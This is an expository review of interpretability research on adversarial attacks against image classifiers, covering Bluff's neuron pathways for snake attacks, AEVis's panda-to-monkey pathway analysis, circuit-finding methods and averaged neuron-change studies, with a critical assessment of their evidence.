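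Bluff sorts the selected neurons into four groups:

| Group | Rule within a module | Example from the snake attack |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | In the top ten for the source class but not the target class | None described |
| Target only | In the top ten for the target class but not the source class | Green leaves, green bumps |
| Shared | In the top ten for both classes | Snake-like patterns |
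| Exploited | In the top five for attacked images but in neither top ten | Blue colour, including blue birds |

Bluff counts a neuron as exploited if it enters the top five under attack and is in the top ten for neither diamondbacks nor vine snakes. This rule is looser than Das and colleagues' description of exploited neurons as ones that neither class activates. A neuron ranked eleventh in mixed5b for vine snakes can qualify, even though it is among the 1.1% of that module's 1,024 neurons most active for vine snakes.

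The size of the attacks is uncertain too, because the paper gives no pixel scale for its limit of 0.5, and InceptionV1 exists in versions with different scales. OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, documents one version whose inputs run from about −1 to 1 and another that subtracts a constant from each colour channel but otherwise keeps the scale of 0 to 255. An l2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the image alters each pixel value by a third of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1, a sixth if they run from −1 to 1, and about a thousandth on the 0 to 255 scale.

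Nobody would see any of these changes, yet Das and colleagues describe their attacks as ranging from imperceptible noise to "high intensity perturbation". They may have measured the distance differently, for example as an average per pixel, which would make 0.5 a large change. Readers can treat 0.5 as a stronger attack than 0.1 but can't compare either value with the limits in other studies.

### The suggested route through blue

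When PGD made the network classify diamondbacks as vine snakes, the attack's pathways included neurons for snake-like patterns. This is expected, since these neurons are important for both classes. The neurons important only for vine snakes included some for green leaves and green bumps. The network presumably learned to use leaves because vine snakes tend to appear among foliage. The exploited neurons responded to blue.

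Das and colleagues were surprised by the blue neurons and proposed that PGD uses them as an alternative route. The attack would activate the blue neurons, which would pass their signal on to the neurons for green leaves and green bumps, and those neurons would push the prediction towards vine snake. If they are right, a defence could block this route.

Bluff's comparison directly supports only the first step of this account, the rise in the blue neurons. Its influence scores show that some signal passes from one neuron to another, but not how much of the later neuron's activation comes from that signal. If a leaf neuron's sum rises by 3 and only 0.4 comes from the blue neurons, the leaf neuron would be almost as active without them. Bluff also does not measure how much any of these neurons adds to the vine snake logit, so the last step is a guess based on what the neurons seem to detect.

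The blue neurons could also be a by-product. Imagine two simple colour detectors, where R, G and B are the red, green and blue values of a patch:

blue = max(0, B − R + 0.25)

green = max(0, G − R + 0.15)

On a brown patch with R = 0.5, G = 0.4 and B = 0.3, both detectors output 0.05. If only the green detector feeds the vine snake logit, an attacker can raise that logit by lowering R, because red inhibits the green detector. Lowering R by 0.1 raises the output of both the green and blue detectors to 0.15. A comparison of activations would show that both had tripled, although the blue detector did not contribute to the error. Diamondbacks are brownish and vine snakes are green, so something similar could have happened in InceptionV1, though nobody has shown that it did.

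Attacking the same diamondback photographs with an unrelated target class, such as armadillo, would help distinguish these explanations. If the blue neurons' activations also rose in that attack, the rise would probably be a general effect of attacking these photographs. If they rose only when the target was vine snake, it would be more credible that the attack uses these neurons as a route to the vine snake class, although the rise could still be a by-product of making the patch greener.

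Das and colleagues give a similar explanation for panda images that PGD caused a classifier to label as armadillos. The attack activated a neuron for brown birds, and they note that armadillos are also small, roundish and brown. According to the paper, this neuron then activated others for scales, bumps and mesh, and together they overwhelmed the neurons that normally indicate a panda.

This story is easier to believe than the one about blue, but perhaps too easy to believe. Das and colleagues explain the panda error by the resemblance between the neuron's label and the target class. In the snake case the label doesn't resemble the target, and they explain the mismatch as a detour. Since they can explain either outcome, neither outcome is much evidence about whether the neurons caused the errors.

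### Death by a thousand cuts

Bluff can also compare two attack strengths, and this produced its most unexpected result. Das and colleagues set the strengths to 0.1 and 0.5, looked at the 30% most activated neurons in each module, and counted the exploited neurons. They reported the counts for three pairs of classes:

| Source class → target class | Exploited neurons at 0.1 | Exploited neurons at 0.5 |
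|---|---|---|
| Diamondback → vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance → street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Giant panda → armadillo | 29 | 8 |

The weaker attack exploited roughly three times as many neurons in every pair. When Das and colleagues looked at photograph patches that strongly activate the extra neurons in the snake attack, they saw spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. They concluded that a weak attack relies on many unrelated features, each contributing a little to the error, and called this tactic "death by a thousand cuts".

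There is some mathematical support for the idea that small contributions are efficient under an l2 limit. Suppose that an attacker can raise the target logit through any of k features, each at the same rate g, and that the pixel patterns for these features are at right angles to one another. Spending the whole limit ε on one feature raises the logit by gε. Dividing it equally gives each feature a change of ε/√k, and the total rise is

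k × g × ε/√k = √k · gε

The attacker gains five times as much with 25 features as with one. This advantage is the same at every attack strength, so it can't explain why a stronger attack would use fewer unrelated features.

The fall in the counts makes sense only if a stronger attack has a better option that a weaker attack can't reach. A neuron for the target class could provide one if it stayed inactive until the image had changed considerably and then had a large effect. As an invented example, suppose that at attack strength ε the 25 unrelated features together raise the logit by 5ε, while the leaf neuron raises it by 20(ε − 0.3) once ε passes 0.3. An attacker would then do better with the unrelated features at a strength of 0.1, where they raise the logit by 0.5 and the leaf neuron has no effect, but with the leaf neuron at 0.5, where it raises the logit by 4 compared with 2.5 for the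 unrelated features. This matches the pattern that Das and colleagues describe.

The explanation is coherent and testable. If it is right, activations of the neurons for green leaves should stay low at first as attack strength increases, then rise steeply at about the point where the exploited neurons drop out of the lists. Bluff already records activations at ten strengths, so testing this would need no new attacks.

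### Other reasons for the counts to fall

The counts could also fall without weak attacks working in any special way. As the strength approaches zero on a fixed set of diamondback photographs, the attacked photographs become the benign ones, so their five most active neurons in each module are the top five for diamondbacks. These are all in the top ten for diamondbacks, so none counts as exploited. On fixed photographs, the count therefore has to start at zero, rise to 28 by a strength of 0.1 and fall to 9 by 0.5. It may do so, but the reported results cover only two of the ten strengths.

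The set of photographs changed with the strength of the attack, because Das and colleagues kept only successful attacks. A weak attack tends to succeed on photographs that the network already came close to labelling as the target class, while a stronger attack can also succeed on photographs where the weaker one failed. The two counts may therefore come from different photographs as well as different attacks.

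This alone can make a neuron appear exploited. Suppose four of ten diamondback photographs have blue sky, and a neuron that responds to blue outputs 6 on those four and 1 on the other six, both before and after an attack. Its median over the ten benign photographs is 1. If the weak attack succeeds only on the four photographs with sky, the median over the attacked images is 6, and the neuron may enter the top five. If the strong attack succeeds on all ten, the median returns to 1 and the neuron drops out. Bluff would then show the neuron as exploited by the weak attack but not by the strong one, although neither attack changed its activation.

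Recounting the exploited neurons using only photographs on which the classifier can be fooled at the lower strength could remove this problem. Every image within 0.1 of a photograph is also within 0.5 of it, so the classifier can also be fooled on these photographs at the higher strength, and both strengths would be compared on the same set. If the weaker attack still had about three times as many exploited neurons, selection could not explain the difference.

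The number of successful attacks also matters, because the median of a small set is unstable. A neuron that responds strongly to one diamondback photograph in five has about a 6% chance of responding strongly to at least three in a random set of five, which would give it a high median. In a set of 900, its chance of responding strongly to most of them is practically zero. Because the network has thousands of neurons, several could easily look important by luck in a small set of photographs, and their labels would have little to do with snakes. The paper mentions sets of more than 900 attacked images but gives no success rate at a strength of 0.1, so it is hard to say how much of the difference chance could explain.

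Another problem is that the lists have a fixed length, so a neuron can lose its place without becoming less active. With five neurons from each of nine modules, there are 45 places for each attack strength, and none of the six reported counts exceeds that. If the counts come from these lists, exploited neurons filled 28 of the 45 places for the weaker snake attack and nine for the stronger one. The phrase about the 30% most activated neurons might instead refer to all the neurons in each module, which would give a list of about 1,646 neurons, also of fixed length.

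Suppose that under a weak attack the five most active neurons in a module are two shared snake neurons, at 9 and 8, and three unrelated ones, at 6, 5.5 and 5. A stronger attack raises the unrelated neurons to 7, 6.5 and 6. It also raises three target-class neurons from 4 or below to 10, 9.5 and 8.5. The top five are now the three target-class neurons and the two snake neurons. The number of exploited neurons has fallen from three to zero, even though all three unrelated neurons have become more active.

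In that case, the counts would still show that target-class neurons are more prominent under stronger attacks, but not that a weak attack relies on more unrelated features than a strong one. Measuring the same 28 neurons at every attack strength would show whether their excitation declines or they only drop in rank.

Das and colleagues report no comparison with random noise either. This gap is less serious than it may seem, because random noise of these sizes has so little effect that it would be a weak control. Attacks towards other target classes would be a stronger one, since they are just as carefully aimed.

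It would also help to repeat the attack from different random starts, since Mądry and colleagues found that these can lead PGD to very different perturbations of the same photograph. If the blue-bird neuron appeared in every run, it would be harder to dismiss as an accident. Repeated runs matter more when the median covers only a handful of photographs, because a median over hundreds already averages out some of this variation.

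Finally, three class pairs are a small sample. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow 999,000 source-target pairs, and the paper gives no reason for reporting these three. All three counts fell, which would happen one time in eight if rises and falls were equally likely. Chance alone is a less convincing explanation because the falls are large, but selection and list length would affect all three pairs in the same way.

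### How far the labels can be trusted

The claim that the exploited features are unrelated to snakes depends on how those features are labelled. Das and colleagues based the labels on feature visualisations and patches of real photographs, both of which show what activates a neuron most. But the images that activate a neuron most can be a poor guide to why it responds to others.

The blue detector from the earlier example illustrates the problem. Its output is highest when a patch has no red and as much blue as possible, so a feature visualisation would be blue or blue-green, and the most activating photographs might well show blue birds or sky. "Blue" would be a reasonable label. But the attack activated the detector by making a brown patch slightly less red, which turned it a dull olive. The label is therefore misleading about how the attack changed the image, even though it correctly describes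 what activates the detector most.

A readable feature visualisation may also leave out the fine-grained pattern an attack uses to activate the neuron. The photograph patches don't supply this pattern, because ordinary photographs seldom contain it.

Polysemantic neurons are a further difficulty, and Das and colleagues acknowledge them as one reason benign and adversarial pathways overlap. A neuron labelled "spider legs" might also respond to thin stems or to the outline of a slender snake, which would make its appearance in an attack on snakes much less strange than its label suggests. The paper reports no check for this, but people who didn't know the classes involved could do one by looking at a wide range of images that activate the neuron, including weakly, and judging whether any resemble the source or target class.

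How later layers use the blue neuron's output may explain the misclassification better than whether the attacked snake looks blue. Later layers receive only numbers. If the neuron outputs 8 for a blue bird and 8 at some position in an attacked snake, it makes the same contribution to the next layer at that position. The label "blue" can help a researcher guess which later neurons and classes normally use the signal. To support that guess, the researcher would have to compare the neuron's activations on attacked snakes and real blue birds, then follow the signal forward to the logits.

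Labelling neurons remains difficult. In *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Bykov (2026) writes that it is still generally unknown what concepts these networks encode and how they use them in decisions. The labels in Bluff are therefore best treated as hypotheses, and the judgement that a group of neurons is unrelated to snakes is less certain than the counts.

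### The planned deletion of neurons

Deleting the exploited neurons would test their role more directly than comparing more activations. *Massif* lists neuron deletion and a user study as future work. Das and colleagues later planned to add deletion to Bluff, so that a user could remove a neuron and immediately see the effect on the pathways and the prediction. They also planned to extend the tool to adversarially trained networks, run user studies and use what they learned to build defences.

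There is little sign that the deletion feature was later added. The instructions for Das and colleagues' public code list scripts that generate attacked images and compute the importance of neurons and the influence of connections, but none that deletes a neuron. A May 2024 record shows that the code was last updated in May 2023.

The two lead researchers' later summaries of their work also don't report whether attacked diamondbacks regain their correct label when someone deletes the blue neurons. Das (2022), in *Understanding, Fortifying and Democratizing AI Security*, describes visualisation as a way to interpret attacks, alongside separate work on defences and teaching tools. Park (2022), in *Interactive Scalable Discovery of Concepts, Evolutions, and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, presents Bluff as a tool for visualising and comparing pathways. Park's other projects included tools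 for grouping neurons by the concept they detect and for showing how attacks mislead systems that recognise human actions, as well as a method for following concepts as a network trains.

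## Tracing the neurons on which a wrong prediction depends

A ranking by activation, like Bluff's, can put a neuron first even if the prediction doesn't depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) raised this objection two years before Bluff, in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. They built their tool, AEVis, with the team that had won two 2017 contests in attacking image classifiers. That team usually treated the most active neurons as the critical ones, but found that a conspicuous second object in a photograph also produces strong activations, so they had to pick out that object's neurons by hand and ignore them.

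The paper's example is a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog that ResNet-101, a convolutional network with 101 layers, classifies correctly. The most active neuron detects a ball, and the second most active detects a dog's head. The network could have learned that balls tend to appear near dogs, so the ball neuron's label doesn't prove that it is irrelevant to the prediction. Testing whether it is irrelevant requires measuring how much the prediction depends on each neuron.

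### The smallest set that preserves the prediction

AEVis searches for the smallest set of neurons that gives nearly the same prediction when all the others output zero. If S is a set of neurons, the tool looks for the S that minimises

(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|²

Here p(x) is the network's prediction for image x, p(x; S) is its prediction when only the neurons in S are working, and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The first term penalises any change in the prediction, and the second penalises larger sets, with λ setting how strongly.

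An exact search is hopeless, because a layer with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets. Liu and colleagues therefore handled each layer separately, leaving all the other layers intact. They also replaced the choice between keeping and removing neuron j with a weight zⱼ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. Finally, they used the gradient to estimate the effect of the weights:

p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σⱼ (1 − zⱼ) aⱼ · ∂p/∂aⱼ

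A neuron's importance now depends on its activation aⱼ multiplied by the rate at which the prediction changes with that activation. For example, if the ball neuron has an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.001, removing it would lower the sheepdog probability by about 0.01. Removing a neuron for dogs' ears with an activation of 4 and a rate of 0.05 would lower the probability by about 0.2.

On the sheepdog photograph, the ball neuron fell out of the method's top five. Most of the five detect features such as a dog's ears and head. One responds to white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the researchers until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white strip between their dark eyes. Someone choosing neurons by their labels would probably have missed this neuron.

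The shortcuts can introduce errors. The gradient may not give an accurate estimate of the effect of removing a neuron altogether, because the change is so large. Each layer's set of neurons preserves the prediction only while the other layers are complete, so keeping only the combined sets might not preserve it.

Searching for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a prediction can also miss neurons that affect it. If one neuron raises the prediction's probability by 0.2 and another lowers it by 0.2, removing both leaves the probability unchanged. The smallest set can then omit both, although removing either one alone would change the result. Attacked images may well produce many such opposing signals, since the original object is still in the picture.

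### Why the smallest set is not unique

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in a longer paper with the same title, found that the search could have more than one good solution. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and extracted two sets of neurons for one picture of a deer. The sets contained different neurons for detecting a deer's head but scored almost equally well on the objective, so the choice between those neurons was close to random.

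This matters little for a single image, but it can make a comparison between images misleading. If the search happens to pick one deer-head neuron for a benign image and the other for its attacked version, the two pathways look different at a point where the network processes both images in the same way. Cao and colleagues said this randomness was why the first version had difficulty showing where the pathway of an attacked image joins that of the target class.

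Their remedy was to favour shared neurons. They extracted the pathways one image at a time and, for image i, minimised

(p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ; zᵢ))² + λ|zᵢ| + γ Σⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₂

The sum runs over the images already processed, so each new pathway is penalized, with weight γ, for differing from the earlier ones. This penalty makes the search choose the same deer-head neuron twice. However, it also makes the search return more similar pathways for images whose pathways really differ, so some of the overlap between an attacked panda and a monkey may come from the penalty.

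Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found a stranger problem with smallest sets, which can include neurons that were silent on the original image. Take a network with two neurons, u and v, where u suppresses v:

v = max(0, 4 − u)

output = 0.8u + v

If the image gives u an activation of 5, then v is 0 and the output is 4. Removing u raises v to 4, and the output is still 4. The set containing only v therefore reproduces the output, although v contributed nothing to it originally.

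To test how severe this problem could become, Khakzar and colleagues designed a search that favours neurons that were silent on the original image. They ran it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and about 69% of the neurons it selected had been silent. They also tested distillation guided routing (DGR), the earlier method that Cao and colleagues compared with their own. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) describes how DGR gives each channel a non-negative weight and most of the weights end up close to zero. When all the weights started at 1, about 8% of the neurons DGR selected had been silent on the original image.

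Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by their contribution instead, for example by activation times gradient, which is always zero for a silent neuron. The 2018 version of AEVis already had this protection because its approximation uses the same product. The 2020 version may have lost it because it adjusts its weights by repeated training steps, as DGR does. Given the 8% figure, the damage would probably be limited, provided the weights start near 1.

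The "smallest" set of parts can mean a set from which no single part can be removed, or the set with the fewest parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy network that outputs 1 when an odd number of its parts output 1. One part copies input x₂ and two others copy input x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing any one part can make the output wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves it correct. A researcher who tested the parts one by one would conclude that all three were essential, when the copy of x₂ is enough.

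Which parts seem important also depends on what replaces a removed part. *FlyHack* (2026) measured the importance of 604 connections in a model of fly motion vision in three ways: by replacing each signal with zero, its average, or its value for a different stimulus. On average, only about six of the 20 most important connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements. The fly model isn't an image classifier, but AEVis uses only one of these replacements, zero.

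### From panda to guenon monkey

The attacked images in the AEVis studies came from the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced it with the update

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients, and μ determines how quickly the weight of older ones decays. The attack starts at the benign image. With T steps of size ε/T, it can't leave the permitted box, so it needs no projection. If μ is zero, it becomes the basic iterative attack, which is PGD without the random start.

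Images made with momentum fool other networks more often. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3 and tested the images on its successor, Inception v4, the success rate was 22.8% without momentum and 48.8% with it. The images made with momentum therefore seem to depend less on the peculiarities of one network, and they may affect somewhat different neurons than plain PGD does.

In the 2018 study, an untargeted version of the attack reduced ResNet-101's accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 96.3% to 0.9%. One of the contest-winning experts chose an image of a panda's head that the network now classified as a guenon, an African monkey, and used AEVis to find out why. Cao and colleagues later invited the same expert to analyse the image again with the improved tool.

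The expert compared the pathways for the benign panda, the attacked panda and a photograph of a guenon monkey. The attacked panda's pathway began to diverge from the benign panda's in an early layer and joined the monkey's near the output. The expert then investigated separately why the network no longer classified the image as a panda and why it classified it as a monkey instead.

To find out why the network no longer recognized the panda, the expert chose a layer where the pathways for the benign and attacked images were already far apart, and looked for the neuron whose activation differed most between them. This neuron responds to round black patches, such as a panda's ear or eye, and was active over the ear in the benign image but not in the attacked one. AEVis traced this difference back to an earlier neuron that detects edges between black and white, which had also failed to respond.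 The edge neuron also contributed most to the features missed in two later layers.

To explain why the classifier wrongly predicted a monkey, the expert worked backwards from the neuron that contributed most to the prediction, a monkey detector. It was active in the top right corner of the picture, where no monkey was visible. An earlier neuron for monkey faces contributed most to that activation, and a still earlier one for animals' eyes contributed most to the face neuron's activation. In the attacked image, a small spot in the corner looked like an eye, and a dark strip between two lighter patches could pass for a nose and cheeks. Together they made a rough monkey's face.

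A similar explanation was given for the cannon that the network classified as a racket. The network failed to detect the cannon's wheel, apparently because an earlier neuron had failed to detect the wheel's shafts. Streaks on the ground activated a neuron for racket nets, and the gun mount activated one for the throat of a racket. Both resemblances were already in the photograph, and the attack strengthened the neurons' responses to them.

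A more recent experiment supports the idea that an attack can act on particular parts of an image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) describes a 20-step targeted PGD attack that made a classifier predict "sombrero". Tracking the prediction for each patch showed that the attack changed specific locations step by step, instead of shifting the whole image evenly towards the new class. This is only one example and doesn't identify the neurons involved, but a false face in one corner would fit the same pattern.

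### What AEVis computed and what the expert inferred

AEVis computed the pathways, the differences in activation and the contribution of earlier neurons to later ones. To find the contributions, it again searched for a smallest set, this time of earlier neurons that preserve a later neuron's activation. This is better evidence than Bluff's influence score because it accounts for how much of the later activation would remain without the earlier neuron.

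The expert named the neurons and proposed the explanation connecting them. Cao and colleagues write that the expert "speculated" that the network missed the edge, therefore missed the ear, and so failed to recognise a panda, and that the expert was convinced after finding the same edge neuron behind the errors in two later layers. Nobody restored the edge neuron's activation in the attacked image to see whether the ear neuron would respond again. It might not have, since the attack could also have changed other inputs to the ear neuron.

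The expert's choices also affected the computed results. When AEVis analyzed everything a neuron responded to in an image, two irrelevant earlier neurons could rank above the relevant one. Cao and colleagues solved this by letting the expert mark the area of interest, which moved the relevant neuron to first place. This is a reasonable way to make the analysis more precise, but a person decided which area to mark and which neuron counted as relevant.

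The explanation of the monkey also changed between the two papers. In 2018 the expert attributed the false face to the dark strip with a lighter strip on each side. But the benign panda image has the same strip, and the network did not classify it as a monkey, so the strip alone can't explain the error. The 2020 explanation, a false eye, is better because the eye differs between the two images. But the first explanation also seemed convincing, which is a reason for caution about the second.

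Liu and colleagues also showed the attacked panda to VGG-16, which classified it as a beagle. A second expert found no clear point where the pathways merged, and suggested that the network had mistaken the panda's black ear for a beagle's nose. This differs from the explanation for ResNet-101, where the attack supposedly worked by hiding the ear. Both explanations could be true, since the networks have different weights, but neither does much to explain how attacks on pandas work in general.

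### How often the pathways diverge and merge

Cao and colleagues also tested the pattern on many more images. They attacked ten photographs from each of 100 ImageNet classes and compared each successful attack with the benign original and with 20 benign photographs of the wrong class. At layer i, they calculated

d(i) = ‖z_adv(i) − z_src(i)‖₂ − ‖z_adv(i) − z_tar(i)‖₂

where z_adv, z_src and z_tar are the neuron weights for the attacked image, the original and a photograph of the wrong class. The value rises as the attacked image's pathway moves away from the original's and towards that of the wrong class. They counted a diverging and merging pattern only if d rose at every one of the last eight layers and was highest at the final layer.

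For each attacked image, they then took the K photographs of the wrong class whose pathways were most similar to its own and counted how many showed the pattern. The top-K score is the average of this count, so its maximum is K. Dividing the score by K gives the share of comparisons in which the pattern appeared.

| K | DGR score | AEVis score | DGR share | AEVis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 | 1.1% | 4.2% |
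| 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 | 2.5% | 4.2% |

AEVis found the pattern more often than DGR did, but missed it in about 96% of comparisons. A top-5 score of 0.209 means that at most 21% of the attacked images showed the pattern with any of their five closest photographs. In a separate test on ten classes, the share for K = 5 ranged from 2.7% for jeeps to 12.9% for pizzas, with pandas at 8.1%. AEVis therefore seldom detects the pattern shown by the panda in the case study.

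The strict definition explains some of this, because a single dip in eight layers disqualifies a pair of pathways that otherwise merge. If d were equally likely to rise or fall at each layer, independently of the others, it would rise eight times in a row by chance in 0.4% of comparisons, well below 4.2%. But changes in neighbouring layers may not be independent, which could make long runs of rises more common. Comparing the attacked image with photographs of an unrelated third class would give a better baseline.

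The scores are weaker evidence that AEVis finds the right neurons. Cao and colleagues had no independent record of the true pathways, so they judged each method by how often it showed the pattern they expected. Their penalty on differences between pathways could raise the scores without making the pathways more accurate.

Pathways can help detect adversarial images even if they don't show what caused an error, because a detector only needs the pathway of an attacked image to look unusual for its predicted class. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several methods that use pathways this way, including DGR.

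### Circuits in newer vision models

Researchers now usually call such a set of parts a circuit. Most work on circuits in image models has selected neurons or channels, as AEVis does. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) instead selects connections in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them with units called attention heads and small neural networks. Selecting connections can help with polysemantic neurons, because one connection may carry a signal that matters to the prediction while another from the same neuron doesn't.

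Vi-CD starts with a photograph and a copy in which the main object has been replaced with plausible background. For each connection, it replaces the signal from the original with the signal from the copy. If the logit of the correct class hardly changes relative to the others, the connection isn't needed and Vi-CD removes it. On one standard vision transformer, the remaining circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. The strongest earlier method needed about ten times as many connections for comparable accuracy.

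The problem of the two deer sets remains, because circuits for the same class had a Jaccard similarity of 0.6 to 0.8 when they were extracted from different samples of photographs. Jaccard similarity is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two circuits of equal size would share about 75% to 89% of their connections. Żukowska and colleagues think the differences reflect real redundancy in the network, and suggest looking for a range of plausible circuits rather than a single correct one.

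They also intervened on circuits involved in typographic attacks, which add a misleading word to a picture and do not use PGD. Weakening the signals in the relevant circuit reduced the success rate of attacks with large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. This is good evidence that the circuits contribute to the error, but visible words may well affect the network through a more consistent route than PGD noise, which can differ completely from one run to the next.

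Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability by running a circuit search on 1,000 random subsets of the photographs and keeping only the neurons that it selects almost every time. With their usual settings for images, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that these neurons would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced any one photograph. On ResNet-101, the best certified circuits used 34% of the channels and reached 95% accuracy, compared with 70% and 83% for the ordinary method.

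The circuits probably scored higher than the whole network, whose accuracy was only 78%, because each circuit is tested only on photographs of its own class, so a bias towards that class raises its score. The guarantee covers changes to the collection of photographs, not changes to the pixels. Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on unusual and corrupted images, but not on PGD images in their main experiments.

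Hadad and colleagues come closest to addressing PGD. They certify that a circuit's logits stay close to the full network's for every image in the ball that PGD searches. They connect the network and the circuit to the same input and use a verification program to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. A circuit that passes must reproduce the network's errors on attacked images in the ball as well as its correct answers.

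Circuits from an ordinary search, which tests agreement only on sampled images, passed this test in only 46.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 19.2% on handwritten digits. A circuit that correctly describes how a network handles a benign image may therefore no longer do so after a change as small as those PGD makes. Circuits built with the verifier passed every time and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 channels instead of 16 on CIFAR-10. But each took about 50 minutes to find, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary search. The method is also still limited to networks much smaller than those in which researchers traced the panda and the snake.

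## Measuring neuron changes across many attacks

The snake study examines one pair of classes in detail and the panda study examines one photograph, so neither can show which changes are typical of attacks. Other researchers have averaged neuron changes over many attacked images and classes. An average is less likely to be skewed by one unusual photograph, but it can hide changes that differ from image to image.

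### Ski resorts and bedrooms

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its neurons by network dissection, a method that scores how well each neuron matches a concept. For each neuron, they marked the parts of the photographs where its activation was in its top 1%. A separate program outlined the objects, parts, materials and colours in the same photographs. The score is

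IoU = (area where the neuron is active and the concept is present) / (area where at least one of these holds)

The neuron's label is the highest-scoring of 1,825 concepts. A label can be useful even if its score is low. One neuron scored only 9% for airplanes, yet its activation alone separated airplanes from other ImageNet objects with 85.6% accuracy.

They also measured each neuron's importance to a class by setting its output to zero and testing how well the network could still distinguish that class from the others. This measure is causal, unlike Bluff's "importance", which is only an activation. For ski resorts, the four most important neurons in the last convolutional layer detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

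The team then attacked a photograph of a ski resort until the network classified it as a bedroom. The highest activations fell for the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons, while they rose for the bed, head and sofa neurons in parts of the photograph that showed none of those things. Across 1,000 images attacked with various target classes, the neurons that changed most were those most important to the source and target classes.

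The result for 1,000 images uses the absolute size of each change, so only the ski resort example shows whether the neurons gained or lost activation. Bau and colleagues used the Carlini–Wagner attack instead of PGD. It looks for a small perturbation that produces the target class, so it may disturb fewer neurons than PGD, which continues after the label has flipped.

### Successful and failed attacks on CIFAR-10

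Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, included attacks that failed as well as those that succeeded. They ranked the neurons for each class in two ways. Leave-one-out ranking sets neuron j to zero and measures how far the logit of class c falls, averaged over images of that class:

importance(j, c) = mean of [z_c(x) − z_c(x without j)] over images x of class c

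The other ranking uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. A neuron ranks high for cats if it tends to be active on images that CLIP matches with the word "cat". This ranking took about 2 minutes for 512 neurons, compared with 28 minutes for leave-one-out ranking. But it shows only a correlation, because a neuron can respond to cats without affecting the cat logit.

Kulkarni and Weng then took the k most important neurons for each class and calculated their average change under attack:

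Δ_c = mean of [A_c(x + δ) − A_c(x)] over images x

Here A_c stands for the activations of the neurons on the list for class c. They ran 50 steps of PGD on five CIFAR-10 networks and expressed the changes as percentages of the benign activations:

| Network | True class, attack succeeds | Predicted class, attack succeeds | Other classes, attack succeeds | True class, attack fails | Other classes, attack fails |
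|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | −17.8 | +15.8 | −0.7 | −51.0 | −19.9 |
| NuAT | −62.7 | +56.9 | −1.4 | −84.8 | −6.6 |
| OAAT | −21.5 | +20.3 | −0.3 | −52.4 | −14.4 |
| DAJAT | −44.8 | +46.6 | +0.9 | −39.8 | +5.1 |
| TRADES-AWP | −19.8 | +23.3 | +2.8 | −13.4 | +13.4 |
| Average | −33.3 | +32.6 | +0.2 | −48.3 | −4.5 |

In successful attacks, the neurons for the true class lost about a third of their activation, and those for the predicted class gained about a third. On average, neurons for the other classes barely changed, and neurons that weren't on any class's list changed by only −0.2%. All five networks had been adversarially trained to resist such attacks, so an ordinary network like InceptionV1 may behave differently.

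Kulkarni and Weng write that failed attacks reduce the activations of all neurons. This is true of the averages, but in two of the five networks, neurons for the other classes became more active.

The failed attacks also show that the true-class neurons can lose a great deal of activation without causing an error. In three of the networks, their activation fell further when the attack failed than when it succeeded. The averages can't establish whether an attack must also raise the neurons of a wrong class to succeed. Kulkarni and Weng separated the winning wrong class from the rest for successful attacks, but averaged all nine wrong classes together for failed ones. That average could hide a large rise in the neurons of the runner-up. For DAJAT, a rise of about 45% for one class and no change for the other eight would produce the 5.1% in the table.

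Part of the result for successful attacks is close to a matter of arithmetic. If they measured the last layer before the logits, where their later defence masks neurons, each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons' average activations āⱼ:

z_c = b_c + Σⱼ wⱼ_c · āⱼ

Removing neuron j then lowers the logit by exactly wⱼ_c · āⱼ, so the neurons at the top of a class's list add the most to its logit. To make the classifier label a cat as a dog, an attack has to raise the dog logit relative to the cat logit. The neurons at the top of the two lists are the obvious ones to change. The small size of the changes in the other neurons is more informative, because the attack could have worked through many small changes to them instead.

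### Neuron sensitivity

Both Bau and colleagues' ranking and leave-one-out ranking start from a neuron's effect on a class. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, started from the change itself. They defined the sensitivity of neuron n as

σ(n) = mean over image pairs of (1/P) Σₚ |aₚ(x) − aₚ(x′)|

where x is the benign image, x′ the attacked one, and p runs over the P positions in the neuron's map. Because the formula uses absolute values, a rise in one place can't cancel a fall in another.

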